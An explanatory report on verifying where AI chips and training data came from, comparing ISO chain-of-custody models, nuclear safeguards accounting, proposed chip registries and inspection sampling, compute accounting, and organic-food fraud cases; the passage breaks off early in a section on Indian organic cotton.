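# Verifying where AI training data and AI chips came from: physical separation and paper-based tracking

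## Provenance claims and the five ways of tracking them

Provenance is where a thing came from and whose hands it has passed through. In AI, questions of provenance arise about both chips and training data. Companies train and run large models on accelerators, which are chips, such as data-centre GPUs, built for the calculations this work needs. Under US export controls, sellers need a government licence to send the most capable accelerators to certain countries or users. The models learn from training data, which consists of enormous quantities of text, images and other material, much of it belonging to people or organisations that may not have agreed to its use. Buyers, regulators and courts seldom see the chips or the data directly, and instead receive claims about their provenance, sometimes with supporting records.

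A company might tell an export regulator that a batch of accelerators is "installed in Malaysia", or a developer might tell a customer that its language model was "trained only on licensed text". Both are provenance claims, and the regulator and the customer need some way to judge whether to believe them.

An inspector can check AI chips by visiting the data centre and comparing their serial numbers with a list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes such a list, in which owners register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and each sale updates the entry. The paper rates this as highly feasible and estimates that it would take less than a year's work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes starting the record earlier, at the factory, and adding each chip's ownership history, declared end use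 and cross-border transfers. It also acknowledges that without routine, credible checks the whole system could end up symbolic.

Training adjusts a model's weights, a very large set of numbers that includes no record of the texts that shaped them. *AIBoMGen* (2026) calls AI models black boxes because users have trouble finding out where, how and on what data a developer trained them. The customer therefore has to trust the developer, or someone who has looked at the developer's records.

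Fairly Trained's *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?* describes a real certificate of roughly this kind, called the Licensed Model certification. It separates AI companies that license their training data from companies that scrape it and claim fair use, the American copyright doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. The word "licensed" is still ambiguous. Fairly Trained itself asks whether a content aggregator may license its creators' work to AI companies, or whether each creator has to agree to each licence. A buyer who cares about authors' consent and a buyer who mainly wants to avoid a lawsuit could interpret the same certificate differently.

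### Four kinds of claim

An origin claim concerns the start of the story: this chip came out of that factory, this article came from that publisher.

A custody claim concerns the chain of custody, which is the recorded sequence of holders and changes between a thing's origin and its present place. For chips, the record can also be used to assign blame. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that when a chip is diverted, meaning that it goes to an unauthorised place or user, the latest holder in the chain should be responsible. Each company would then have a reason to worry about the company it sells to. For data, the changes matter as much as the holders. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) defines data provenance as a detailed record of where data originated and of every transformation before a training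 algorithm takes it in.

Claims about present location can become outdated, unlike claims about origin. A chip made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia on Monday can be on a plane on Tuesday.

The last kind is the exclusion claim, which has the form "contains nothing from X". The word "only" makes "trained only on licensed text" an exclusion claim. A developer could produce a thousand genuine licences without establishing it, because the claim is that no unlicensed text was used. The Malaysian claim also implies an exclusion, since the regulator probably doesn't care about Malaysia itself and wants to know that the chips are not somewhere forbidden. Locating a single numbered chip in Malaysia is enough to show this for that chip, because it can't be in two places at once. Most of the difference between the two cases arises because a text can be in many places at once, so finding it in one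 doesn't rule out the others.

Exclusion claims also take more evidence to check. UNTP's *Chain of Custody and Mass Balance*, part of a draft United Nations specification for digital supply-chain records, compares the evidence that different checks need. An auditor needs the amount in, the amount out and an allowance for waste to reconcile a factory's declared quantities, but needs to see all the inputs, outputs and production processes to show that nothing undeclared came in. Factories almost always treat this information as trade secrets.

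### The five models

Certification schemes for food, timber, fish and minerals faced these problems long before AI developers did, but used conflicting terms for their solutions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) tried to standardize the terms in *Chain of custody* (2020), numbered ISO 22095, which defines five "chain of custody models". Here, "model" means a method of controlling inputs, outputs and related information, not an AI model.

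A custody model protects a "specified characteristic" of the goods. ISO distinguishes characteristics of the product from characteristics of how it was produced. Some production methods are visible in the product, such as the grinding of wood. Others, such as sustainable farming or the absence of child labour, normally leave no mark. Licensing leaves no mark on text either. A paragraph reads the same whether or not the developer paid for it, so evidence that it was licensed has to come from records about it.

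The standard covers materials and products, but not services as final outputs. ISO does not let anyone use it alone to support a claim, because a well-kept chain from a farm to a shop can't show that the farm deserved its certificate. Its worked examples include lamb, fruit juice, steel bars, palm oil and electricity. Several AI papers propose a "chain of custody" for accelerators, but applying ISO's five models to chips is an analogy, and applying them to training data is a looser one. The analogy fits some cases better than others.

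The models are easiest to tell apart with an example. Suppose a dealer takes in 100 tonnes of palm oil and loses none in handling. Sixty tonnes qualify as sustainable, 35 from estate A and 25 from estate B, and the other 40 do not.

| Model | Mixing allowed | What the dealer may claim | What one claimed tonne contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | None | 35 tonnes "from A", 25 tonnes "from B" | Oil from the named estate |
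| Segregated | Qualifying oil with qualifying oil | 60 tonnes as qualifying | Qualifying oil, estate unknown |
| Controlled blending | Qualifying with other oil, in a known proportion | 100 tonnes as "60% qualifying" | 0.6 tonnes of qualifying oil |
| Mass balance, rolling average | Qualifying with other oil | 100 tonnes at an average of 60% | An unknown share, averaging 60% |
| Mass balance, credits | Qualifying with other oil | 60 tonnes as qualifying | Anything from none to all |
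| Book and claim | Any; the certificates leave the oil behind | 60 certificates, for sale separately | Oil of any kind, from any supplier |

Identity preservation and segregation differ only if the claim includes the source. ISO illustrates identity preservation with lamb from one named farm, and segregation with clothes made of 100% recycled material, which may come from any number of collectors. In both cases, the buyer gets the product the label describes.

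Controlled blending lets the dealer mix in the 40 tonnes, but the dealer must know the proportion of qualifying oil in every batch at all times. One of ISO's examples is a carton of juice that is half apple and half pear. The dealer therefore has to keep the qualifying oil separate until mixing, because otherwise the 60% would only be a guess.

Under mass balance, the oil mixes in unknown proportions, and accounts limit how much the dealer may sell as qualifying. The dealer can keep these accounts in two ways. With the rolling-average method, the dealer calculates the qualifying share of the input over a set period and labels the output with that average. The average here is 60%, though one drum might hold 80% and the next 30%. With the credit method, the 60 qualifying tonnes become 60 credits, and the dealer uses one credit for each tonne sold as qualifying and may not overdraw the account.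 The dealer sells 60 tonnes with the claim and 40 without it, and any one of the 60 may contain no qualifying oil.

In the simplest case, where all 100 tonnes go out, at least 20 of the 60 claimed tonnes must really qualify, however the oil flowed, because only 40 of the 100 are non-qualifying. More complex cases may have no such minimum. In January 2026 ISO published a separate part on mass balance, *Chain of custody* (2026), Part 2, partly because users applied the method differently and risked confusing others. Under its rules, a company can carry unused credits into the next accounting period while they remain valid and, on certain conditions, move credits between its sites even if the sites have no physical link. A customer of the receiving site could then buy 60 claimed tonnes and get no qualifying oil.

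Part 2 also defines non-proportional attribution, in which a company assigns its credits to one or more outputs regardless of each output's share of the total. A refiner that makes both cooking oil and soap ingredients from the same tank could assign every credit to the cooking oil if that is the product customers pay extra for. This is legitimate, but it means that a buyer who reads "mass balance certified" as a description of what is in the bottle has misread it. ISO's wording for palm oil is more careful: "This product contributes to the production of certified sustainable palm oil."

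One tie to the goods survives. Under mass balance, a company can't sell the characteristic to another company without also selling it some oil.

Book and claim removes the link between the claim and the physical goods. When qualifying goods enter the market, the scheme issues certificates, which companies may trade separately from the goods. A soap maker elsewhere in the same market could buy ordinary oil from another supplier, buy the dealer's 60 certificates, and make the claim. The dealer would then have to sell its own 60 tonnes as ordinary oil. Part 3 of ISO's *Chain of custody* (2026), also from January 2026, sets the rules for this trade. The owner of a certificate has the sole right to the claim, and retires the certificate to make it. The claim means that somebody produced the goods and that nobody else is taking credit for them. Renewable electricity is the standard case, because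 no supplier can sort the power in a shared grid. A certificate for safe peanuts elsewhere doesn't show that the peanuts someone is eating are safe, and ISO notes that the method is unsuitable for purposes such as tracing the safety of food or medicines.

A company may pass goods on under its supplier's model or a physically weaker one, but not a stronger one. For example, oil that has been through a mass balance tank can't later be passed on as segregated.

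Some lists now have a sixth entry. *Chain of Custody Models and Definitions Guidance* (2025), from ISEAL, an association of sustainability schemes, adds "controlled mass balance". As UNTP describes it, every input must first meet a baseline, and only the extra characteristic is tracked through the accounts. In the example, the 40 tonnes not certified as sustainable might still have to be legally grown. The dealer could then make an exclusion claim about illegal oil, but not about unsustainable oil.

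### Which models suit the two AI claims

ISO divides buyers' expectations into two groups. Buyers with item-based expectations want the item they receive to have the claimed characteristic. Those with market-based expectations are satisfied if their purchase leads to more goods with that characteristic in the market as a whole. Mass balance and book and claim serve only market-based expectations.

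"Trained only on licensed text" is an item-based claim, because it covers every text in the training data. Under the credit method, a developer could train a model on 60 licensed books and 40 pirated ones, then sell 60% of the model's answers as "licensed". An author whose book was pirated would object, and a court probably would not accept the label either. Controlled blending would let the developer truthfully say "60% of the training text was licensed", but that is a different claim from the one the customer heard. The original claim requires segregation, or identity preservation if the customer also wants to know which publishers supplied the text.

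"Installed in Malaysia" is also an item-based claim, because the regulator has particular chips in mind. But chips of the same type are interchangeable in use, so a regulator might accept a full count showing that none are missing. Some rules about chips also concern only volume. In January 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce described a trade deal with Taiwan under which Taiwanese companies building new American chip factories may import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity free of certain duties during the approved construction period. Companies pay a reduced rate on imports above that quota. To apply the quota, customs officers need a reliable running total, regardless of which chips it includes. This resembles a mass balance account, although the deal doesn't use that term. It suggests that the right model depends more on how the claim will be used than on whether the goods are chips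 or oil.

One factory can use several models at once. In UNTP's example, a mill keeps organic cotton on its own production line, so its organic claim rests on segregation. The organic bales come from farms that use different amounts of water, and the mill mixes them, so its water claim for the same cloth rests on mass balance. An AI developer might likewise keep licensed text strictly apart from scraped text while mixing publishers, languages and dates within the licensed text. If asked whether it "segregates its data", the developer could truthfully say yes, but the answer would be nearly useless without specifying which attribute it segregates the data by.

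### Separation needs records too

Physical separation and bookkeeping differ only in degree as evidence, because separation also relies on paperwork. A locked tank of qualifying oil looks the same as a locked tank of other oil, and only a delivery note tells them apart. ISO therefore asks for purchase documents, production records, stock records and transport details under every tracking model. Even for identity-preserved goods, it requires evidence that output is in line with input. UNTP gives the example of a cotton mill that buys 40 certified tonnes and sells 60 tonnes of cloth under the certificate. The mill's segregation claim fails however carefully it kept its lines apart, just as a mass balance claim would.

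Records can follow a single item by its serial number instead of tracking material in bulk. In one of ISO's examples, a steel mill melts scrap from many sources, so the steel is a controlled blend, and then rolls marks into each bar that identify the country and the mill. The bar's maker stays identifiable until a builder uses the bar. An AI accelerator is rather similar. Its materials come from many sources, and nobody tries to trace each gram of copper, but the finished chip can carry its own serial number for life.

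How firmly a record sticks to a thing depends on a few tools from cryptography:

- A hash is a short string of digits calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way of building a second file to match a given one.
- A digital signature is a code that the holder of a secret key attaches to a record. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed and whether the record has changed since.
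- An attestation is a signed statement by a device about its own identity or state, made with a key held in its hardware. It does for a chip what a number printed on the casing can't, because a label is easy to copy.

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recommends recording hashes or signatures at various points in the data supply chain so that a later reader can detect tampering. *AIBoMGen* builds on in-toto, a framework that produces a signed record of each step in making software, and applies it to model training.

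These tools protect a record once somebody has made it, but they can't ensure that it is true. A developer can hash a pirated novel and sign the entry "licensed", and both the hash and the signature will verify. UNTP notes that a valid signature also doesn't rule out that the same party signed a contradictory record and gave it to someone else. Its remedy is for both sides of a transfer to sign for the same quantity, so that a false entry requires both to lie.

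### Chips can be counted, data can be copied

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses two terms from economics. A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it, and rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Accelerators are both. Whoever possesses a chip decides who can run calculations on it, including customers who rent it over the internet, and can cut off a hacker after noticing the intrusion. Data is excludable only until it is published. After that, anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost, and taking down the original does not remove the copies.

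Chips are also discrete units that can be counted. A chip that leaves one warehouse must turn up in another, break, or go missing, and an auditor can discover that it is missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips below the 14-nanometre class as of 2023, which makes a registry easier to enforce than it would be for goods with many scattered producers. The paper likens such a registry, which would track chips from fabrication to destruction, to nuclear material accountancy, the practice of checking declared quantities of uranium and plutonium against measured ones.

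A ledger of quantities needs a total that stays constant, and data doesn't provide one. A publisher that sends a developer 1,000 articles still has all 1,000, and an unlicensed copy of a novel can enter a training set without any other copy going missing. Processing the data makes counting harder. Suppose the developer splits the articles into passages, removes duplicates, and has another AI system rewrite each article as five summaries. Its licensed items could defensibly be counted as 1,000 or 6,000, or, if it then deletes the originals, as 5,000 or none. A mill can measure the rate at which palm fruit yields oil, which ISO calls a conversion factor, but there is no such rate between an article and its paraphrases.

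A hash identifies one exact version of a file, so it works well for identity preservation but poorly for exclusion claims. If a scraped article has its headline removed, it has a new hash and won't match anything on a list of forbidden files.

Training then mixes the remaining data. OpenMined, a group that works on privacy technology, describes two difficulties in *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* (2025). The copy problem is that an owner who hands over data for training loses control of every later use. The addition problem is that a sum doesn't reveal which numbers were added. In OpenMined's example, someone who has only the number 7 can't tell whether it came from 1 + 6 or 2 + 5. Training a neural network consists largely of additions like this, because each step adds small adjustments from many texts to the same weights.

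The comparison to a sum is slightly exaggerated, because a model sometimes memorises a passage and reproduces it word for word, which is a kind of trace. OpenMined proposes a different design, in which shared skills such as grammar would stay in the weights, while facts particular to one source would sit in separate stores that the source's owner could switch off. This would be something like segregation inside the model. It assumes that networks can separate the two kinds of knowledge without losing too much performance, which OpenMined lists as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

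With today's designs, a developer can get a fixed total for a given moment by freezing the training files, hashing each one and counting the tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The count will be exact for those files, but it does not establish that the developer trained the model on those files and no others.

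## What counting and sampling can prove

To find out whether anything has gone missing from a site, an auditor compares a count of what is there with the figure that the records predict:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = unaccounted-for difference

Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 accelerators, receives 2,000 and sends 600 to other sites or to scrap. According to its records, it should end the year with 11,400. A year-end count of 11,388 would leave 12 chips unaccounted for. The shortfall could be due to theft or to a clerk entering a delivery twice, so it is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove theft.

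Nuclear safeguards use the same equation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries keep their civilian uranium and plutonium out of weapons. Plant operators take stock at intervals, governments report the results, and inspectors compare the records with delivery papers and take some measurements. The agency calls the difference between the recorded amount and the amount found when taking stock "material unaccounted for" (MUF).

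### Counting items and measuring bulk material

At nuclear sites that hold items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects a difference of zero and treats anything else as a problem. At sites that handle powders and liquids in bulk, it expects some difference even when everyone is honest, because no measurement is exact and processing leaves residues behind.

The normal error depends on the kind of plant. The IAEA puts it at 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, and 25% for separate waste stores. These are standard deviations, so somewhat larger errors are also common. If an extraction plant handles 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakes, the normal error is 8 kg, which the agency estimates may be enough for a bomb.

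Suppose inspectors at that plant investigate only differences above 16 kg, because a lower limit would lead them to accuse honest operators too often. A thief who takes 8 kg would then trigger an investigation only about 16% of the time. The IAEA calls hiding a theft inside the measurement error "diversion into MUF". Adding up the differences over several periods helps a bit, because repeated thefts add up while random errors tend to cancel.

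A plant at Tokai in Japan shows how large these differences can become. According to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003), the government announced in January 2003 that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since it began operating. That is about 26 times the 8 kg figure. By April the government had cut the gap to 59 kg, The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported. It had traced 106 kg to liquid waste, attributed 29 kg to radioactive decay, and concluded that 12 kg had probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes.

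Part of the trouble was that the "receipts" in Tokai's balance were an estimate, because nobody can weigh the plutonium that forms inside a working reactor. The operator had also mismeasured its waste. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the agency and Japan agreed in 1996 to sample the waste tanks at random. By 1998 the samples had shown that the operator's declarations were inaccurate, although inspectors had been visiting the plant since 1977.

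The remaining 59 kg was a little under 1% of the 6.9 tonnes that the plant had extracted, which is normal for this type of plant. It was also enough for seven bombs at 8 kg each. The agency said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, and it may well have been right, but its confidence can't have come from the balance alone, because a 59 kg discrepancy can't rule out the theft of 8 kg.

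The 12 chips missing from the data centre are only about 0.1% of its stock. A discrepancy that small would be an excellent result for a plutonium plant, which measures material in bulk. But accelerators are counted as individual items, so measurement error can't explain the missing chips.

### Registries from factory to scrapping

Several proposals would apply this kind of accounting to chips worldwide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for enforcing international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, six would track chip production, and three would send inspectors into the factories.

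*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes one such system. To determine total output, inspectors would monitor production lines at the few factories able to make advanced chips. The silicon wafers would then move by secure transport to the plants that cut and package them, and whoever held them last would be responsible for any losses. When a chip reached its final owner, its unique number and the owner's name would go into a directory, and the owner would have to report any resale or damage. Inspectors would test the directory by picking entries at random and asking to see those chips.

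Other proposals differ mainly in who runs the registry and how much it covers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that the United States and its allies start one with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international body that would register data centres, chip factories and chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

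| Proposal | Who keeps the registry | What it records | How older chips enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | A consortium of governments | Each chip's number and owner | Governments may be unable to locate some of them |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | The United States and its allies | Ownership and transfers, from factory to destruction | Reports from six companies would start the registry |
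| Aarne and Petrie | An international body | Chips, data centres, factories and chipmaking equipment | A census using chipmakers' records and any government registries |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | A central regulator | Each chip's owner and location | Owners declare them and inspectors count them |

The six-company registry looks like the quickest to set up, since those companies already keep good records and most of them answer to one government. But having most of them under one government would also give China little reason to trust the registry. The wider scope that Aarne and Petrie propose addresses a different weakness. If a factory secretly makes chips and never registers them, the registry's totals will still match, so someone has to inspect the production lines too.

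Reports of scrapped chips need the same scrutiny. The IAEA lists overstating what has left a site, including discards, among the standard methods of concealment. An owner of accelerators could report 100 working chips as burnt out and sell them, and its ledger would still balance. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility that destroys them. Shavit would tolerate small losses but investigate when one owner reports many chips lost or wrecked.

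### How many chips to check

An inspector can check for missing chips without looking at every one. If 5% of the chips in a registry are missing and the inspector picks entries at random, each pick has a 95% chance of being a chip that is present. The chance that 59 picks are all present is 0.95^59, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip.

That assumes the inspector will notice that a chip is missing. The owner may put a substitute in its place, and if substitutes pass inspection nine times in ten, each check has a 0.5% chance of exposing one. The chance of catching the owner with 59 checks then falls to 1 − 0.995^59, or about 26%.

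The general formula for the number of checks is n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − m × d). Here p is the chance of detection that the inspector wants, m is the share of chips that are missing, and d is the chance that a check on a missing chip exposes it. For a 95% chance of detection in a large stock, the numbers are:

| Share missing | Checks if every gap is obvious | Checks if substitutes pass nine times in ten |
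|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 29,956 |

The right-hand column is probably too optimistic, because it is calculated as if each inspection's result were independent of the others. Identical fakes are more likely to all pass a given test or all fail it. If they all pass, 30,000 checks will catch no more fakes than 59, and the inspector needs a different test.

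The size of the stock hardly affects these numbers. Fifty-nine checks detect a missing 5% about as well in a stock of a million chips as in one of 10,000. But 5% of a million is 50,000 chips, enough for a very large data centre. To detect a fixed number of missing chips, inspectors have to make more checks as the stock grows. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. To have a 95% chance of noticing that 1,000 of those are missing, inspectors would need to check about 60,500.

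A clean sample is also easy to over-read. If 59 checks turn up nothing, the inspector has good evidence against a 5% loss and very little against a 0.5% loss. Aarne and Petrie give a similar example from the factory, where inspectors would closely examine one finished device in a thousand. If a batch contains 1,000 sabotaged devices, one of them should turn up in the sample on average, but the chance of catching at least one is only 63%. (Their footnote labels this as the chance of catching none, though the formula is the right one for at least one.)

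Shavit uses the same reasoning to work out how many inspections it would take to catch a forbidden training run. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory, and an inspector has to find one chip with an incriminating fingerprint. The missing share m becomes the share of chips that must take part in the run, H / (aTC), where H is the number of calculations in the run, a is the number one chip can do in a day, T is the length of the run in days, and C is the number of chips in the stock. The detection chance d becomes the chance that a participating chip has saved at least one fingerprint, 1 − e^(−fM), where f is the number saved per day and M is the number of days between rounds of inspection. With one fingerprint every ten days and monthly rounds, d is about 95%. Because inspectors get another try in each round, they need only M/T of the usual number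 of checks each time.

Shavit estimates that catching a training run of about 10^25 calculations with 90% probability would take about 232,000 chip checks a year, given a stock of 10 million chips that are each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number grows in proportion to the stock, so 20.2 million such chips would require about 470 inspectors. That is a lot, but not unreasonable for a treaty between large countries.

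### Frauds that leave the ledger balanced

All of these calculations start from the owner's initial declaration of its chips. If the owner leaves 5,000 chips off that list, the books will still balance every year afterwards, and sampling won't find the missing chips because inspectors pick from the list. The IAEA uses special early inspections to verify a country's initial report. Since the 1990s, besides checking that declared material is there, it has also tried to check whether declarations are complete.

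For chips, the proposed remedy is the census from chipmakers' sales records. Aarne and Petrie expect it to cover most chips fairly easily, since a few multinational companies own most of them, but they concede that a government could press companies to falsify their records. According to figures in Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI had already traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a company that owns them. It had matched only 15% of the total to identified buildings, though it was looking only for large and visible ones. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner.

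That comparison is in effect the balance equation for the whole world, comparing production with known holdings. It gives a rough estimate of how many chips are undeclared, but not where they are. Satellites can reliably pick out data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the tracking of new ones does. Shavit is a bit more hopeful, arguing that old chips matter less as newer ones overtake them. That seems right over a decade, but it would probably do little to help an agreement made next year.

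Inspectors must also check for substitution. The IAEA lists replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies as a type of nuclear fraud, so its inspectors measure the radiation from items as well as counting them. For chips, Shavit proposes that the inspector compare the serial number, which manufacturers often burn into the chip itself, with the number on the list. An owner could still fill a rack with dummy servers bearing the right labels, so an attestation of the chip's identity is a stronger check.

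An owner can also get one item counted at two sites. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" when a plant with a shortage takes material from another plant for the length of an inspection, then sends it back. To catch this, the agency inspects both plants at the same time or within a short period. At some fuel factories it makes surprise visits instead, and has the operator file production data continuously so that the operator can't adjust the figures once inspectors arrive. Serial numbers make borrowing harder for chips, since the same number would appear at both sites. The borrower would have to disguise each chip as a missing one, which turns the fraud into substitution. But serial numbers help only if inspectors read them and compare their lists, and if inspectors just count servers, borrowing is as easy as it is with fuel.

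Finally, the holder may have bribed or threatened the inspector. Equations can't detect this, because the inspector supplies the figure for closing stock. For the factories that make security processors for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie propose keeping one representative of each major bloc on site at all times and sending finished processors to randomly chosen testing facilities, so that a cheater can't know whom to bribe or threaten. Both ideas should carry over to data centres, since an American and a Chinese inspector counting the same racks are unlikely to take a bribe from the same person.

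Owners can also collude with each other. Shavit considers several companies that each lend a few chips to a forbidden training run, so that an audit of any one of them would probably find nothing. The remedy is to sample from all owners as if they were one, but this takes many more checks, so it is practical only for the largest runs.

### Balancing computation

The same kind of sum works for the calculations in a training run. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses the standard approximation:

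calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are mostly the model's weights. The factor of six comes from the roughly two operations per parameter that the chips do to process each token, plus another four to work out how to adjust the model. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

An auditor can compare this with what the developer's chips could have done. Shavit puts an H100 at about 10^15 operations a second, so the declared run would take 73,000 chip-days at full speed. If the developer had 2,000 H100s for 100 days, or 200,000 chip-days, the other 127,000 need an explanation. They might have gone to an undeclared model, but they might also have gone to failed runs, small experiments or work for customers, so an excess suggests undeclared training without proving it.

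*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this approach "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a record of what its chips did, and a verifier confirms parts of it, for instance by rerunning some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The data centre doesn't have to explain every chip-hour, but it then has to argue that the unverified ones are too few for a violation.

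Inspectors can count chips, but they have to estimate the work those chips did, as they would the amount of plutonium in a pipe. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If the developer's chips ran at 40% of full speed, the declared run used 182,000 of the 200,000 available chip-days, leaving 18,000. If the developer instead claims 36.5%, the declared run appears to use all 200,000. An auditor would have trouble showing that the lower figure is false, and the hidden 18,000 chip-days would be enough to train another model on Chinchilla's scale.

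Better meters would narrow the gap. H100s count their own operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers these counters weak against a determined cheat, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging. It also found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on self-reported figures for training compute, with no independent technical check. This reliance matters most where the law depends on the total, as in the EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

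Even a perfect meter would do little to verify claims about the content of training data, because the formula includes the number of tokens but not their content. If a developer replaces a licensed novel of 120,000 tokens with a pirated one of the same length, the calculation still gives 6.3 × 10^24. The count also includes repeats, so training on one book twice takes as much compute as training once on two books of that length.

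Adding text is almost as hard to detect as swapping it. Ten thousand pirated novels of 100,000 tokens each come to a billion tokens, less than 0.01% of 15 trillion. Training on them would take about five extra chip-days at full speed, out of 73,000. To catch either trick, an auditor needs a record of which text the developer used at each step, such as a training-run transcript that others can check against the finished model.

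## How physical separation and mass balance have fared in other trades

Companies that sell organic food, textiles and biofuels have used these tracking models for years, and investigators have documented several large frauds against them. The palm oil dealer from the earlier example, who has 60 tonnes of certified oil and 40 tonnes of ordinary oil, could cheat in any of three ways:

- Buy the 40 ordinary tonnes with a false certificate, so that all 100 appear to qualify. Every custody model would accept them, because each one starts from the label that the goods arrive with.
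- Let the two oils mix in the tank and sell 60 tonnes as segregated. This is a lie under segregation but normal practice under mass balance.
- Sell 80 tonnes as certified after buying only 60, which breaks both models.

Auditors detect overselling, which UNTP calls "volume inflation", by comparing declared quantities. They need other evidence, such as an implausible yield or a laboratory test, to find undeclared oil.

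| Failure | Under segregation | Under mass balance | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False label at the origin | Goes unnoticed | Goes unnoticed | Comparing sales with what the source could produce |
| Mixing on the way | Breaks the claim | Allowed | Inspections, sometimes product tests |
| Selling more than came in | Breaks the claim | Breaks the claim | Comparing quantities in and out |

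### Organic grain in the United States

Randy Constant, a farmer and grain broker in Missouri, sold corn and soybeans as certified organic feed, mostly for chickens and cattle. US organic rules require businesses to keep organic crops separate from non-organic ones, and a private certifier inspects each certified business every year. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Field of Schemes Fraud Results in Over a Decade in Federal Prison* (2019), Constant sold more than 11.5 million bushels between 2010 and 2017, enough to fill about 3,600 rail cars, and falsely sold over 90% of it as organic. His grain sales came to at least $142 million. A federal judge sentenced him to more than ten years in prison.

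Constant told customers that he had grown the grain on his own certified fields. Some of it did come from those fields, but they had been sprayed with unauthorised chemicals. Some was organic grain mixed with ordinary grain. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chillicothe man pleads guilty* (2020) explains that most of the loss came from grain Constant had bought from other farmers. Better-separated bins would not have prevented this, because most of the grain had not come from his certified fields in the first place. The mixing probably helped hide the fraud. A food fraud researcher quoted in The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* (2019) calls this "salting", adding a little of the real product to throw inspectors off.

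The inspections were not very demanding. Farmers hire their own certifiers and usually get days or weeks of notice before a visit. Salina Post's *Former Kan. ag businessman ran one of the biggest frauds in history* (2020), a reprint of a Kansas City Star investigation, describes a 2010 government audit of four certifiers responsible for 5,000 farms and other businesses. None of the four tested crops for chemical residues. One inspector who visited Constant's farms in about 2007 remembered finding everything in order.

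The quantities Constant sold were much harder to explain than his fields. In 2016 he sold the equivalent of 7% of the comparable organic corn and 8% of the organic soybeans grown in the whole country, more than he had the organic land to grow. A competitor noticed that he was selling too much grain too cheaply and tipped off the government. In KUNC's *Missouri farmer pleads guilty to $140 million organic grain fraud scheme* (2018), Mark Kastel, who co-founded an organic watchdog, instead credited buyers who found genetically modified (GM) grain. But about eight months later he told The Counter that the investigation happened only because others in the industry had reported Constant. The prosecutor also credits a competitor, so the tip probably did lead to the investigation.

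A GM test did catch one of Constant's shipments much earlier, in 2007. A processor received a rail car of his "organic" soybeans, and one sample tested 20% GM, according to The Organic & Non-GMO Report's *Major newspaper cites Organic & Non-GMO Report as first media outlet*. The processor lost $100,000 on the beans and complained to its certifier, but nothing came of it. Salina Post reports that Constant never again tried to pass off GM grain as organic. In effect, he learned from the test to buy ordinary grain that wasn't GM.

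The U.S. Department of Agriculture eventually responded with *National Organic Program (NOP); Strengthening Organic Enforcement* (2023), a rule that cites the Constant case. Certifiers now have to make unannounced visits to at least 5% of the businesses they certify. At every annual inspection, they must trace goods back to the previous certified business and carry out a "mass-balance audit". This audit checks that a business claiming segregation bought or grew enough organic material to account for what it sold. It doesn't allow any mixing, despite its name.

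USDA says these checks would have helped stop the fraud earlier, which seems right provided the inspector sees all the sales. Constant's former business partner came to suspect that their joint company's books had covered only about a third of what Constant sold as organic in 2006, with the rest going through another company. If he was right, an audit of the joint company would have balanced. The rule partly closes this gap by requiring more brokers to get certified. In a separate $71 million case in South Dakota, the people responsible had lost their certification and then set up new brokerages, which didn't need to be certified at the time.

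### Organic cotton from India

India produces about half of the world's organic cotton. The Indian government's certification programme covers this cotton only up to the farm, and private textile labels take over at the gin, where machines separate the fibre from the seed. From then on, the seller passes on a transaction certificate with each sale. Companies in the trade claim to keep organic cotton physically separate at every step.

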